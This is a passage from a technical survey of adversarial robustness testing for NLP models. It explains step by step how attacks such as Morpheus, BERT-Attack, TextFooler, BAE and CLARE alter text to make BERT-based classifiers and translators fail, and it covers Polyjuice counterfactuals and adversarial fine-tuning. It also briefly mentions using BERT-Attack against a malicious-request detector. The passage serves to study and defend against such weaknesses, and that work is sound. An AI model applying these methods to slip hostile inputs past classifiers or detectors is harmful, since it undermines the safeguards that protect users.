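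### Could a person have written these sentences?

Tan and colleagues randomly chose 130 altered examples from each dataset, drawing only on those that had lowered a model's score by more than 50 points of F1 or 15 points of BLEU. They had three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rate each example. The workers saw the original beside the altered version and judged who could have written the altered version and how likely the two were to mean the same thing. One group of workers was unrestricted, and the other contained only native speakers of U.S. English, selected with a survey and a fluency test.

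| Share of ratings | U.S. natives, questions | U.S. natives, news | Unrestricted, questions | Unrestricted, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A native speaker could have written it | 12% | 26% | 23% | 33% |
| A second-language speaker could have | 43% | 42% | 54% | 53% |
| A beginner could have | 32% | 23% | 17% | 10% |
| No human would have | 14% | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| Same meaning at least somewhat likely | 84% | 89% | 93% | 94% |
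| Same meaning highly likely | 53% | 62% | 34% | 41% |

The paper's headline figure, that people found about 95% of the sentences plausible, comes from the unrestricted group. The U.S. group rejected the altered questions about twice as often and attributed more of them to beginners. Tan and colleagues suggest that non-native raters are more used to such errors and more forgiving of them. The U.S. raters gave more top ratings and more negative ratings for meaning, so neither group was consistently stricter on it.

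Of the implausible sentences, 48% contained a change from "is" or "are" to "am" or "been", so a tester could remove many of them by restricting the forms of "be". The rating form named second-language speakers as possible writers, which may have made the raters more generous. Learners may also rarely write some of the sentences that they could plausibly write.

### Weak points rather than typical errors

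Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Morpheus finds the examples hardest for the target model, not the errors that second-language speakers typically make, and that some of its sentences are unrealistic as a result. They counted the inflections in the successful attacks on SpanBERT and found that the counts differed clearly from those in the original questions, especially for singular nouns, plural nouns and "-ing" forms. Plural nouns and "-ing" forms were uncommon in the original data. They conjecture that the search finds contexts in which the model has rarely seen a particular form.

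Real learners' errors follow a different pattern from Morpheus's changes. The Chinese adults in Canada often left out endings, and they left out one ending more often than another. Morpheus can add an ending as easily as drop one, and it selects changes only by their effect on the model's loss.

A tester who wants realistic errors can sample them at the rates found in learners' writing. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, do this for errors in verbs, prepositions, spelling, and determiners such as "a" and "the". Their verb errors are 51% wrong tenses, 30% wrong forms and 19% wrong agreement, matching the proportions in a collection of corrected learner texts. They alter 5–30% of the words, because learner texts typically have errors in 10–20%. They prepare all the prompts in advance, so every model receives the same inputs.

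Marcuzzi and colleagues' results also show that a test of inflections leaves out errors that can do more damage. In one benchmark, a model must decide which of two workers a pronoun refers to, and they measure how much more accurate it is when the answer fits a gender stereotype. When 30% of the words contained errors, verb errors widened this gap by 4.4 points on average across five models, and preposition errors widened it by 8.2. Morpheus never changes a preposition, so even a perfect search over inflections would not find the worst case for learners' English as a whole. However, Marcuzzi and colleagues did not check their artificial errors against human judgements or real learners' texts.

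### What does training on altered endings achieve?

Tan and colleagues next tried to repair the models by adversarial fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little longer on altered examples. Running Morpheus on the whole training set would have taken too long, so they counted how often each inflection appeared in the successful attacks and used those frequencies to pick random inflections for the training texts. They made four altered copies of each text and kept the original.

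They then ran a new Morpheus search on the repaired model, since a model may resist old attacks and still fail on new ones. Before the repair, the attack reduced SpanBERT's F1 on answerable questions by 21.52%. After one pass through the new training data, a new attack reduced it by 4.65%.

| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Renewed attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 88.52 | 86.80 | 69.47 | 82.76 |
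| Transformer-big (BLEU) | 43.16 | 39.84 | 20.57 | 31.43 |

SpanBERT gained 13.3 points under attack and lost 1.7 points on clean questions. The translation model gained 10.9 points and lost 3.3. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often users write harmful text. If every question were either clean or as harmful as Morpheus could make it, the repaired SpanBERT would be the better choice once more than about 11% of questions were harmful. For the translation model, the threshold would be about 23%. Most real learners' sentences do less harm than a targeted attack, so the gain per sentence would be smaller and the thresholds higher.

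Further training gave mixed results. After four passes, SpanBERT's clean score on all questions, answerable or not, had recovered to 87.08, just below the original 87.71, but its clean score on answerable questions had fallen slightly further. The translation model regained some of its clean score but became less robust to new attacks.

The search may have contributed little to the repair, because random inflections seem to provide most of the protection, even though they are a poor way to discover the weakness. When the researchers picked inflections with equal probability instead of using the frequencies from the attacks, the original attack examples lowered the repaired SpanBERT's score on answerable questions by 1.62%, compared with 1.87% when they used the frequencies. Equal probabilities gave a lower clean score on answerable questions but a higher one on all questions.

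Tan and colleagues compare this kind of repair to treating a symptom, because developers must repeat it for every dataset. *Mind Your Inflections!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, supports that concern. It tested BERT on MultiNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Morpheus lowered BERT's accuracy from 83.44% to 58.70%, though the follow-up has no random baseline for comparison. After adversarial fine-tuning, the model scored 83.87% under a renewed attack on familiar kinds of text but only 75.77% on unfamiliar kinds. The 83.87% figure needs some caution because it is slightly above the model's clean score of 83.86%, and a search that can keep the original text should not raise accuracy.

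The follow-up proposes changing the model's input instead. Its method, Base-Inflection Encoding, splits "returned" into "return" and a symbol for the past tense, so the model receives the same root whatever the ending. After one extra round of training on ordinary data, BERT scored about 81% under attack on both familiar and unfamiliar text. The method relies on part-of-speech labeling software, which also makes mistakes on unusual sentences.

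The loss on clean text may not be inevitable either. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned translation models on sentences with one wrong article, preposition or noun number. They measured the results with COMET, an automatic measure trained to judge translation quality. On clean English–Spanish text, the multilingual model M2M100 scored 77.51 after training on preposition errors and 77.14 after training on the correct versions of the sentences. One error per sentence is much milder than the training data in the Morpheus experiment, which may be why the clean score did not drop.

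### From writing to speech

Learners also make inflection errors when they speak, but Morpheus cannot swap word forms directly in a recording. *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called Speech-MORPHEUS, which changes the written transcript instead. It uses a text translation model to choose the damaging forms, then converts the altered transcript to synthetic speech. Before the search, it removes forms that sound the same as the original. This matters in French, where "parle" and "parles" differ in writing but not in speech.

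The researchers tested systems that translate speech directly, from English into German, Catalan and Arabic and from French into English. They report that their strongest baseline, which includes the large pre-trained translation model NLLB, scored an average of 5.2 BLEU lower on the altered synthetic speech than on the original human recordings. That difference also reflects the change from human to synthetic voice, and the systems generally translate the clean synthetic voice better than the human recordings. Compared with the same synthetic voice reading the unaltered transcripts, the average loss is 8.8 BLEU.

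| Direction | Human recording | Synthetic voice, unaltered | Synthetic voice, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 28.1 | 32.8 | 22.9 |
| English–Catalan | 30.8 | 37.5 | 25.5 |
| English–Arabic | 20.6 | 24.1 | 17.4 |
| French–English | 31.9 | 31.4 | 24.7 |

The experiment has no comparison with random inflections, so it cannot show how much of this loss comes from the search. The attack also chooses word forms that harm a text model and then uses them on a speech system. Searching directly on the speech system might find more damaging forms. The synthetic voice isolates the effect of word forms but lacks the hesitations and accents of real learners.

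To make the systems more robust, Issam and colleagues train them to represent a spoken word and its written form in nearly the same way. In further training, they replace the representations of some spoken words with those of altered written words, so they don't need to generate altered speech. On average across the four language directions, the smaller systems trained this way scored 3.4 BLEU higher under attack than an ordinary baseline. On the original recordings, they scored 0.6 BLEU lower than before the further training. Training on altered synthetic speech gave a further 1.4 BLEU under attack but left the systems 3.6 BLEU below the ordinary baseline on the original recordings.

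## How does BERT-Attack use a language model to choose damaging words?

BERT-Attack replaces whole words, so it can find failures that changing word endings would not reveal. The replacements must be found automatically and preserve the sentence's meaning, which is hard because few words have exact substitutes. Li and colleagues used BERT to generate the replacements and tested the method mainly on BERT-based classifiers.

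### TextFooler and its fixed neighbours

Li and colleagues compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* TextFooler takes its replacements from fixed word embeddings adjusted by counter-fitting, which moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the target model's probability for the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the label, add the gain of the new label to the score.
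2. Start with the word that has the highest score and list up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among the embeddings.
3. Remove neighbours that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining neighbour into the sentence and compare the new sentence with the old one, using a separate model called the Universal Sentence Encoder. Remove neighbours that make the two sentences too dissimilar.
5. Run the target model on the rest. If any of them causes an error, choose the one that gives the most similar sentence. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the correct label's probability most and go on to the next word.

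The sentence check removes some very poor candidates. In a film review that mentions a "melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the check and with "mise" when it didn't.

Because the embeddings are fixed, a word has the same neighbours in every sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a list of synonyms for "poor" may include "broke" although "terrible" fits the sentence. Jin and colleagues report similar errors in their own output, such as "testify the ransom money" in a sentence about one man showing the money to another.

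### Why BERT sees the word it is replacing

A masked language model predicts words from the whole sentence, so the candidate replacements for "poor" in a restaurant review differ from those in a report on household incomes. Developers train BERT to predict hidden words, but Li and colleagues give it the complete sentence, including the word they want to replace.

BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible when BERT predicts replacements for it. The word then influences the prediction at its own position, so the candidates tend to be closer to it in meaning than guesses from the context alone. This also takes less computation, because one run of BERT on the unmasked sentence yields candidates for every position, while masking the words one at a time would require a separate run for each.

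BERT-Attack generates all its candidates in a single run on the original sentence, but it may already have changed several other words by the time it uses them. Two replacements that each fit the original sentence may therefore not fit together. The paper does not discuss this drawback.

Leaving the word visible improves the candidates only a little. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked BERT's top 30 candidates for words in news stories against a dictionary database. On average, 0.14 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense when the word was visible, and 0.08 when hidden. TextFooler's embeddings supplied 0.22. (Chiang and Lee attribute the hidden-word method to BERT-Attack and the visible-word method to BAE, the reverse of what the original papers describe.) These counts show that fitting the context is a much weaker requirement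 than keeping the meaning, although a word can be an acceptable replacement without being a dictionary synonym.

### The two stages

In the first stage, BERT-Attack ranks the words by their importance to the target model. Let $S$ be the sentence, $y$ its correct label and $o_y(S)$ the target model's logit for that label. Let $S_{\setminus w_i}$ be the sentence with the word $w_i$ replaced by BERT's mask symbol. The importance of the word is the drop in the logit:

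$$I_{w_i} = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\setminus w_i}).$$

The attack considers only a set percentage of the words, starting with the most important.

The second stage replaces them.

1. Run BERT once on the unmasked sentence and take its $K$ most probable words at each position.
2. Go to the most important word. Discard candidates that are stop words, meaning very common words such as "the" and "of". If the task is sentiment classification, also discard antonyms, using a synonym resource.
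3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and run the target model.
4. Stop as soon as the target model gives a wrong label.
5. If no candidate causes an error, keep the one that lowers the correct label's logit most and go on to the next word.

For the earlier example, "It is great for kids", suppose the target model gives "positive" a logit of 2 and "negative" a logit that stays at 0, and that the attack may alter two of the five words. The numbers and candidates in this example are invented.

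| Word | Logit when masked | Importance | Candidates and resulting logits | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.3 | 1.7 | good 1.7, big 0.9, fine 0.6 | fine |
| kids | 1.4 | 0.6 | children 0.5, toddlers −0.2 | toddlers |

BERT might also predict "terrible" as a replacement for "great", but the antonym filter would remove it. After the first replacement, the model still classifies the sentence as positive, though by a smaller margin. The second replacement lowers the logit below 0, so the model labels "It is fine for toddlers" as negative. Each replacement seems small, but the final sentence is weaker praise and refers to a narrower group of children.

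Like Morpheus, BERT-Attack is greedy. It accepts the first replacement that changes the target model's prediction, whereas TextFooler tries all the admissible candidates for a word and picks the successful one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Stopping early uses fewer queries but may miss a better replacement.

Rare words take extra steps to replace because BERT's vocabulary doesn't contain them whole. BERT splits such a word into pieces and makes a separate prediction for each. If a word has $t$ pieces and there are $K$ candidates for each, there are $K^t$ combinations. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) describes BERT-Attack as using 48 candidates, which would give 110,592 combinations for a three-piece word. The attack joins the pieces of each combination into a word, uses BERT to compute its perplexity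 (a measure of how improbable the text is under the model) and keeps the $K$ combinations with the lowest values.

Skipping the rare words that get split would weaken the attack only slightly. On Yelp reviews, the target model's accuracy under attack was 5.1% with these words included and 7.1% without them.

### How did it compare with TextFooler in 2020?

Li and colleagues attacked BERT models trained for several tasks, using 1,000 test texts for each. Yelp and IMDB contain reviews, AG contains news stories to sort by topic, and SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI) contain pairs of sentences. For each pair, the model judges whether the first sentence (the premise) supports the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The attack alters one sentence in the pair. In the table, BERT-Attack's figure comes before TextFooler's.

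| Task | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6 | 5.1 / 6.6 | 4.1 / 12.8 | 273 / 743 |
| IMDB | 90.9 | 11.4 / 13.6 | 4.4 / 6.1 | 454 / 1,134 |
| AG | 94.2 | 10.6 / 12.5 | 15.4 / 22.0 | 213 / 357 |
| SNLI, hypothesis | 89.4 | 7.4 / 4.0 | 12.4 / 18.5 | 16 / 60 |
| MNLI, hypothesis | 85.1 | 7.9 / 9.6 | 8.8 / 15.2 | 19 / 78 |
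| MNLI, premise | 85.1 | 11.9 / 25.3 | 7.9 / 26.5 | 44 / 152 |

With the models of 2020, the two attacks did about equal damage on most tasks, though TextFooler did more on SNLI hypotheses. On Yelp, the attack success rate was about 95% for BERT-Attack and 93% for TextFooler. The attacks differed more in efficiency. In Yelp reviews, which averaged 157 words in this test, BERT-Attack changed about six words and TextFooler about twenty. Both attacks use roughly one query per word to rank the words. To find replacements, BERT-Attack then used about 116 more queries and TextFooler about 586. On IMDB, BERT-Attack took 16 seconds per review and TextFooler 42.

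The TextFooler figures for Yelp differ slightly from their source. The published version of *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) reports a clean accuracy of 97.0%, 13.9% of words changed and 827 queries. Using those numbers would slightly widen BERT-Attack's lead.

Such results depend on the test settings. A rival team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), retested both attacks in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, using their own BERT classifier and shorter texts. On Yelp, BERT-Attack succeeded on 71.8% of the reviews and TextFooler on 77.0%, the reverse of the original order. BERT-Attack was ahead on the other three tasks in their main comparison, including AG, where it succeeded on 63.4% of the texts and TextFooler on 56.1%. On Yelp it still changed fewer words than TextFooler, and it added 0.27 grammatical errors per text, compared with 1.23.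 BERT-Attack's lighter, more grammatical editing is therefore a more dependable advantage than its higher success rate.

### What the word ranking contributes

To test the first stage, Li and colleagues changed the order in which the attack visits the words of MNLI sentences.

| Order | Accuracy under attack (%) | Words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Random | 20.2 | 12.2 |
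| Least important first | 27.2 | 15.0 |

The ranking makes the attack stronger and lets it change fewer words. But even the worst possible order cut the model's accuracy from 85.1% to 27.2%, about three quarters of the full attack's loss, so most of the damage comes from the choice of replacements. TextFooler depended more on its ranking. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead, BERT's accuracy under attack on SNLI rose from 4.0% to 59.2%. However, they held the share of changed words constant, while BERT-Attack could make up for a bad order by changing more words.

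BERT-Attack is not an average-case test under any of these orders, because even when the position is random, the attack still picks the replacement that hurts the model most. The paper does not test replacements drawn at random from BERT's candidates and kept regardless of their effect, which would be the equivalent of the random endings in the Morpheus experiment. Its results therefore can't show how much an ordinary change of wording would harm these classifiers.

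The success rate also rises with the number of candidates, $K$. Li and colleagues found that sentence similarity fell by less than 2% as they increased $K$, and concluded that the additional candidates were all reasonable. That conclusion relies on the similarity score, and Garg and Ramakrishnan's results for BAE give reason to doubt it.

### Other models and further training

BERT-Attack can also target models unrelated to BERT. On Yelp, it cut the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of network, from 96.0% to 1.1%. But as with Morpheus, the altered texts do much less harm to models other than the one they were made for. On IMDB reviews altered to fool one model, the others kept 71–87% accuracy, compared with 10–12% when the attack targeted each model directly. Altered MNLI sentences fooled other models more often, leaving them with 43–60% accuracy.

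Li and colleagues don't explain the difference between the tasks. It may arise because the altered MNLI sentences more often have a new correct answer. Any competent model would then change its answer too, and the test would count each change as an error.

BERT-Attack also trained the MNLI model further on altered sentences from its training set. Its clean accuracy fell slightly, from 85.1% to 84.6%, and its accuracy under a new attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%. The attack still removed nearly three quarters of the trained model's correct answers. Similar training had protected SpanBERT far better against Morpheus, perhaps because Morpheus chooses from a word's few inflected forms, while BERT-Attack has dozens of candidate replacements. Training on altered sentences can also teach a model mistakes if some of the changes make the original labels wrong.

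### Did human readers still give the original answer?

To check the labels, Li and colleagues mixed 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two tasks. Three people labeled each text and rated its grammar and meaning. The researchers used the majority label and averaged the ratings.

| | Label accuracy | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 0.91 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| IMDB, altered | 0.85 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
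| MNLI, original | 0.90 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| MNLI, altered | 0.70 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

On IMDB reviews, human accuracy fell by 6 points and the target model's by almost 80, so changes in meaning cannot explain most of the model's errors. A 200-word review also contains plenty of evidence of the writer's opinion besides the replaced words.

The MNLI result is less reassuring, because people agreed with the assigned label on 90% of the original pairs but only 70% of the altered ones. Li and colleagues point out that the two sentences in a pair share many words, and that replacing a shared word makes the relation harder to judge. In such cases, the label is no longer a reliable standard for judging the model. If the whole drop reflects labels that the attack made wrong or unclear, about 22% of the altered pairs have such labels. The attack would then have produced about 60 genuine new errors per 100 original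 pairs, instead of the 77 that the accuracy figures imply. By this rough correction from a small sample, the model still has a serious weakness, but the accuracy figures considerably overstate it.

The attack's rules may contribute to the problem. BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, since "The food was good" and "The food was bad" are equally fluent. Li and colleagues remove antonyms only for sentiment tasks, although replacing a word with its opposite can also turn a supported hypothesis into a contradicted one. They acknowledge in their conclusion that some candidates are antonyms or irrelevant words. Other researchers have since examined the output of these attacks more closely and found many more invalid replacements.

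### BAE and CLARE

Two other attacks from 2020 also use masked language models. They differ from BERT-Attack mainly in the transformation, one of the four parts of an attack that Morris and colleagues distinguish.

| Attack | Source of new words | Possible edits |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Neighbours in fixed embeddings | Replace |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, with the old word visible | Replace |
| BAE | BERT, with the old word hidden | Replace, or insert beside a word |
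| CLARE | A small version of RoBERTa, with the old word hidden | Replace, insert, or merge two words into one |

BAE uses more filters to compensate for hiding the original word. It checks sentence similarity and, for replacements, the part of speech. Replacement alone lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on 100 Yelp reviews from 95% to 31%, while TextFooler lowered it to 27%. Replacing a word and then inserting another beside it lowered accuracy to 12%.

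Garg and Ramakrishnan found that combining replacement with insertion scored higher on sentence similarity than replacement alone, but human readers rated the resulting texts as less natural and recognised their sentiment less often. Inserting a word leaves all the others in place, so the similarity score stays high even when the new word changes the message. Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that the score is a poor substitute for human judgement, and the same caution applies to Li and colleagues' claim about larger values of $K$.

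CLARE, the attack by Li, Zhang and colleagues, finds the best replacement, insertion and merger at every position, then starts with the edit that most lowers the probability of the correct label. BERT-Attack instead ranks positions before choosing the new words. On AG news stories, a version of CLARE restricted to replacements succeeded on 66.7% of the texts, compared with 63.4% for BERT-Attack, and the full version succeeded on 79.1%. When the researchers removed the requirement that new words be probable in their context, success rose to 95.7%, but the texts became much less fluent, so the increase should not be mistaken for a better search.

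Inserting a single word can affect the right answer. In one MNLI premise, a woman snaps her fingers and says a word, "but nothing happened". CLARE changed this to "nothing unexpected happened", which leaves open whether her spell worked.

Garg and Ramakrishnan also doubt that BERT is the best tool for attacking BERT, because the words it predicts may do little to disturb a classifier built from the same model. Li, Zhang and colleagues make a similar conjecture. CLARE had to change 8.3% of the words in the AG stories when BERT supplied the words, compared with 6.1% when the small RoBERTa did, for almost the same success rate.

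### Which kind of variation caused the failure?

Unlike Morpheus, BERT-Attack needs no list of inflected forms or part-of-speech software, so a tester could use it in any language that has a good masked language model. It does need logits from the target model and enough context for BERT to make useful predictions. Li and colleagues expect it to work less well on extremely short sentences and suggest adding ordinary synonym replacement for those.

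It also assumes that a fluent text with a similar meaning is a valid input, which is not true for every system. *WADBERT* (2026) used BERT-Attack on a detector of malicious web requests. The altered requests had similarity scores above 0.92, but the paper warns that such scores do not guarantee that a request still follows the web protocol or carries out the attack.

The attack does not limit the kind of change it makes. In one IMDB review, it replaced "highly recommend" with "inordinately recommend", and the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative. "Inordinately" is rarer and more formal than "highly", and usually means "too much". Any of these differences could have caused the error. In another review the attack replaced "story" with "plot", and in an MNLI premise it replaced "some" with "many". The IMDB accuracy of 11.4% combines failures on rare vocabulary, near-synonyms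 and real changes of meaning, so we can't tell from it how many there are of each.

Tan and colleagues object to using such attacks as reliability tests because they mix dimensions. They argue that a worst-case score is a valid lower bound for a dimension only if the tester restricts the candidates to that dimension. Morpheus meets this condition for inflection, although its limited search may miss the worst case. A BERT-Attack score reflects whatever mixture of changes BERT's predictions allow, and no group of users writes with that mixture.

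A defender of BERT-Attack could argue that mixing dimensions is useful because a test restricted to known dimensions finds failures only along those dimensions. Few testers would think to check whether swapping "story" for "plot" reverses the classification of a long, plainly negative review. Li and colleagues infer from such cases that review classifiers, unlike human readers, rely on a handful of words. Malicious users also have no reason to limit their changes to one dimension.

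The reply is convincing for the individual examples but not for the summary score. A tester who finds the "plot" failure can make the same swap in a thousand other reviews and measure how often that one kind of change alters the answer. If the attack changed several words, the tester must first find out which of them matter. The attack changes about six words in an average Yelp review, which gives 64 combinations of old and new words, few enough to test them all.

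## How does Polyjuice generate varied counterfactual sentences?

Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice in 2021 to produce many small rewrites of a sentence, some of which change the correct answer. It is not designed to preserve the meaning of the source sentence. Unlike BERT-Attack, it lets a tester choose the kind of change, such as a negation or a different number.

### Which failures can a counterfactual reveal?

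Attacks such as Morpheus and BERT-Attack test whether a model's prediction changes after edits that are assumed to preserve the correct answer. A counterfactual test can also catch a model that fails to change its prediction when the correct answer changes.

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer stays the same | Correct | Failure, which an attack looks for |
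| Correct answer changes | Failure, which an attack ignores | Correct if it matches the new answer |

The table covers cases where the model was right about the source sentence. In the running example, a classifier correctly labels "It is great for kids" as positive, but wrongly gives the same label to "It is great for no one" and "It is scary for kids". An attack would reject these last two sentences because their meaning has changed.

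### From a source sentence to a rewrite

Polyjuice is a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 writes from left to right, continuing whatever text it receives. Wu and colleagues trained it on pairs of similar sentences, arranging each pair in a fixed order:

1. the source sentence, followed by a marker that announces a change;
2. a control code, which is a word naming the kind of change;
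3. the new sentence with blanks in place of some of its words;
4. the words that fill the blanks.

For example, the source may be "It is great for kids", the code "negation" and the blanked sentence "It is ___ great for ___". Polyjuice fills the blanks with "not" and "children", which gives "It is not great for children". A blank can cover one word, a phrase or the whole sentence. Users who want less control can leave out the blanked sentence, or both it and the code, and Polyjuice will generate the missing parts.

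The training data came from 186,451 sentence pairs, including paraphrases, sentences with swapped words and counterfactuals written by people. A program compared the two sentences in each pair and assigned a code for the change between them. If a pair contained several changes, it used the code for the change that altered the meaning most.

The table shows the paper's outputs for "A dog is embraced by the woman". The last column shows whether the new sentence must be true if the original is true.

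| Code | Kind of change | Output | Must it be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Add or remove a negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman | No |
| Quantifier | Change a number or amount | Three dogs are embraced by the woman | No |
| Lexical | Replace a word, keeping its part of speech | A dog is attacked by the woman | No |
| Resemantic | Replace a short phrase | A dog is wrapped in a blanket | No |
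| Insert | Add a short phrase | A dog is embraced by the little woman | No |
| Delete | Remove a short phrase | A dog is embraced | Yes |
| Restructure | Change the grammatical structure | A dog is hugging the woman | No |
| Shuffle | Move or swap phrases | A woman is embraced by the dog | No |

The codes describe the form of an edit but do not determine how it affects the answer. Turning a passive sentence into an active one can preserve its meaning, but the "restructure" output reverses who is hugging whom.

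### How well does the control work?

Wu and colleagues compared Polyjuice with three other generators on 300 sentences. RoBERTa replaced single words, and Google's T5 filled gaps with phrases of any length. Ordinary GPT-2 was given only the first two words of each sentence, so its outputs were unlikely to stay close to the source. In the table, lower overlap means a generator's outputs differ more from one another, and lower distance means their grammatical structure is closer to the source.

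| Generator | Overlap among outputs | Distance from source |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.47 | 1.32 |
| Polyjuice | 0.34 | 2.13 |
| T5 | 0.12 | 3.50 |
| GPT-2, not fine-tuned | 0.18 | 6.35 |

Polyjuice is a compromise between RoBERTa's small edits and T5's freer ones. To replace "for kids" in the running example, T5 generated "to meet you", while Polyjuice generated "for any audience".

To test the codes, the researchers checked whether at least one of the top three outputs contained the requested kind of change. For negation, the success rate was 47%, compared with 5% for a version of Polyjuice trained without codes. For quantifiers, it was 56%, compared with 50%. Some of the failed requests were impossible because the blank was in the wrong place or the sentence had nothing suitable to change.

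Crowd workers also judged that a native speaker was likely to have written 78% of the altered film reviews, 76% of the altered questions and 86% of the altered sentences from SNLI. These rates are adequate if people check every sentence, but an automatic test would include many awkward ones. Polyjuice's fluency filter removes a sentence only if its log-probability under GPT-2 is more than 10 points lower than its source's. With natural logarithms, that lets through sentences up to about 22,000 times less probable than the source.

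### Who supplies the correct answer?

Polyjuice generates sentences without labels, so Wu and colleagues paid crowd workers to label them. The workers saw each source text with its label, then labeled three altered versions and rejected any that were not fluent. The researchers kept an example only if two workers agreed on its label. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes borderline cases that might be hard for a model.

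Labeling took a median of 10 seconds per sentence in the inference task, or about 36 seconds per usable example after quality control. In an earlier project, people took about two minutes to write one such counterfactual from scratch. The paper's claim of around 70% less effort comes from comparing these two separate projects, and the two-minute figure excludes quality control.

Polyjuice saves less time if the tester needs examples whose correct answer has changed, because 40–63% of the labeled sentences, depending on the task, kept their original answer. If these shares apply to the inference task, each example with a changed answer took 60–97 seconds, a saving of roughly 20–50%.

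Wu and colleagues used the answer-changing examples as contrast sets, which test whether a model still answers correctly after a small edit changes the right answer. The table shows the accuracy of the best model they tested on each task.

| Task | Source texts (%) | Contrast set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.9 |
| Inference between two sentences | 91.6 | 72.3 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 87.5 | 75.3 |

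Accuracy had fallen by an average of 9.8 points across a range of tasks on contrast sets written by experts. The Polyjuice sets therefore expose a similar weakness without experts having to write them. But they leave out every edit that kept the original answer, so their scores don't measure average accuracy over all of Polyjuice's output.

### Can a program do the labeling?

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) object in *AutoCAD* that Polyjuice is "untargeted" and therefore still needs human labelers. Their system starts with a target label. It uses a classifier to find the words that most influence the current label, removes them, and has T5 fill the gaps to fit the target label. It keeps the result only if the classifier predicts that label.

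This helps produce training data, but the last step is a problem for testing. If the target model resembles the classifier, the filter will remove many of the sentences the target model gets wrong, which are the ones the tester wants to find.

In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept Polyjuice as the generator and tried to reduce the human labeling. They trained a second classifier on 100 labeled counterfactuals to predict the altered text's label from the source text, its label and the altered text. They used this classifier to label 900 more examples, then trained a sentiment model on all 1,000. The table shows the sentiment model's errors on new Polyjuice sentences for three codes.

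| Counterfactuals used in training | Negation (%) | Delete (%) | Lexical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| 100 with human labels | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| The same 100, plus 900 with assumed labels | 14.6 | 7.8 | 4.3 |
| The same 100, plus 900 labeled by the second classifier | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Each added example was assumed to have the same label as its source sentence, or the opposite label if it was a negation. For seven of the eight codes, the model made more errors after training with 900 of these examples added than after training on the 100 human-labeled examples alone.

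The second classifier did about as well as full human labeling, but both the training and test sentences came from Polyjuice. When Balashankar and colleagues left negations out of all the counterfactual training data, the error on negations rose from 2.2% to 11.2%. They also did not check the quality of the automatically labeled sentences, so a tester should still have people label a sample.

### Exploring one model's errors

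Control codes are useful when a tester suspects a particular weakness. In inference datasets, sentences containing a negation often contradict the sentence they are paired with, so a model may learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. To test this, Wu and colleagues took 895 pairs that a RoBERTa model had correctly labeled neutral, meaning that the first sentence neither supports nor contradicts the second, and had Polyjuice negate the second sentence.

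Adding "not" or "n't" changed the prediction to "contradiction" about 43% of the time. Replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" did so 92.8% of the time. For example, the model predicted that "A woman is holding a baby by a window" contradicts "No woman is looking out the window", although the woman by the window may be looking elsewhere.

These percentages are rates of changed predictions, and some of the changes may be correct. A tester can use them to decide where to look, but needs labels to calculate error rates. The same caution applies to the paper's analysis of numbers. When Polyjuice replaced one number with another in a second sentence that followed from the first, the model changed its answer 64.7% of the time. The rate fell to 30.2% when the first sentence did not state the number, as in "a boy and a girl". This suggests the model was matching number words instead of counting.

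### Does training on counterfactuals make models more robust?

Wu and colleagues trained RoBERTa models on a mixture of ordinary and Polyjuice examples, and compared them with models trained on the same total number of ordinary examples. The sentiment model with 2,000 counterfactuals among its 6,000 examples did about as well on familiar film reviews as the model trained only on ordinary examples. It was more accurate on two sets of Twitter posts, scoring 90.7% compared with 88.9% on one and 86.4% compared with 84.8% on the other.

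Accuracy rose most, from 86.5% to 89.7%, on film reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the sentiment. However, Polyjuice's training data included rewritten reviews from the same project, so Polyjuice may have learned the kind of edit that this test contains. Accuracy rose less, by 1.8 points, on a separate set of expert-edited reviews that the researchers kept out of Polyjuice's training data.

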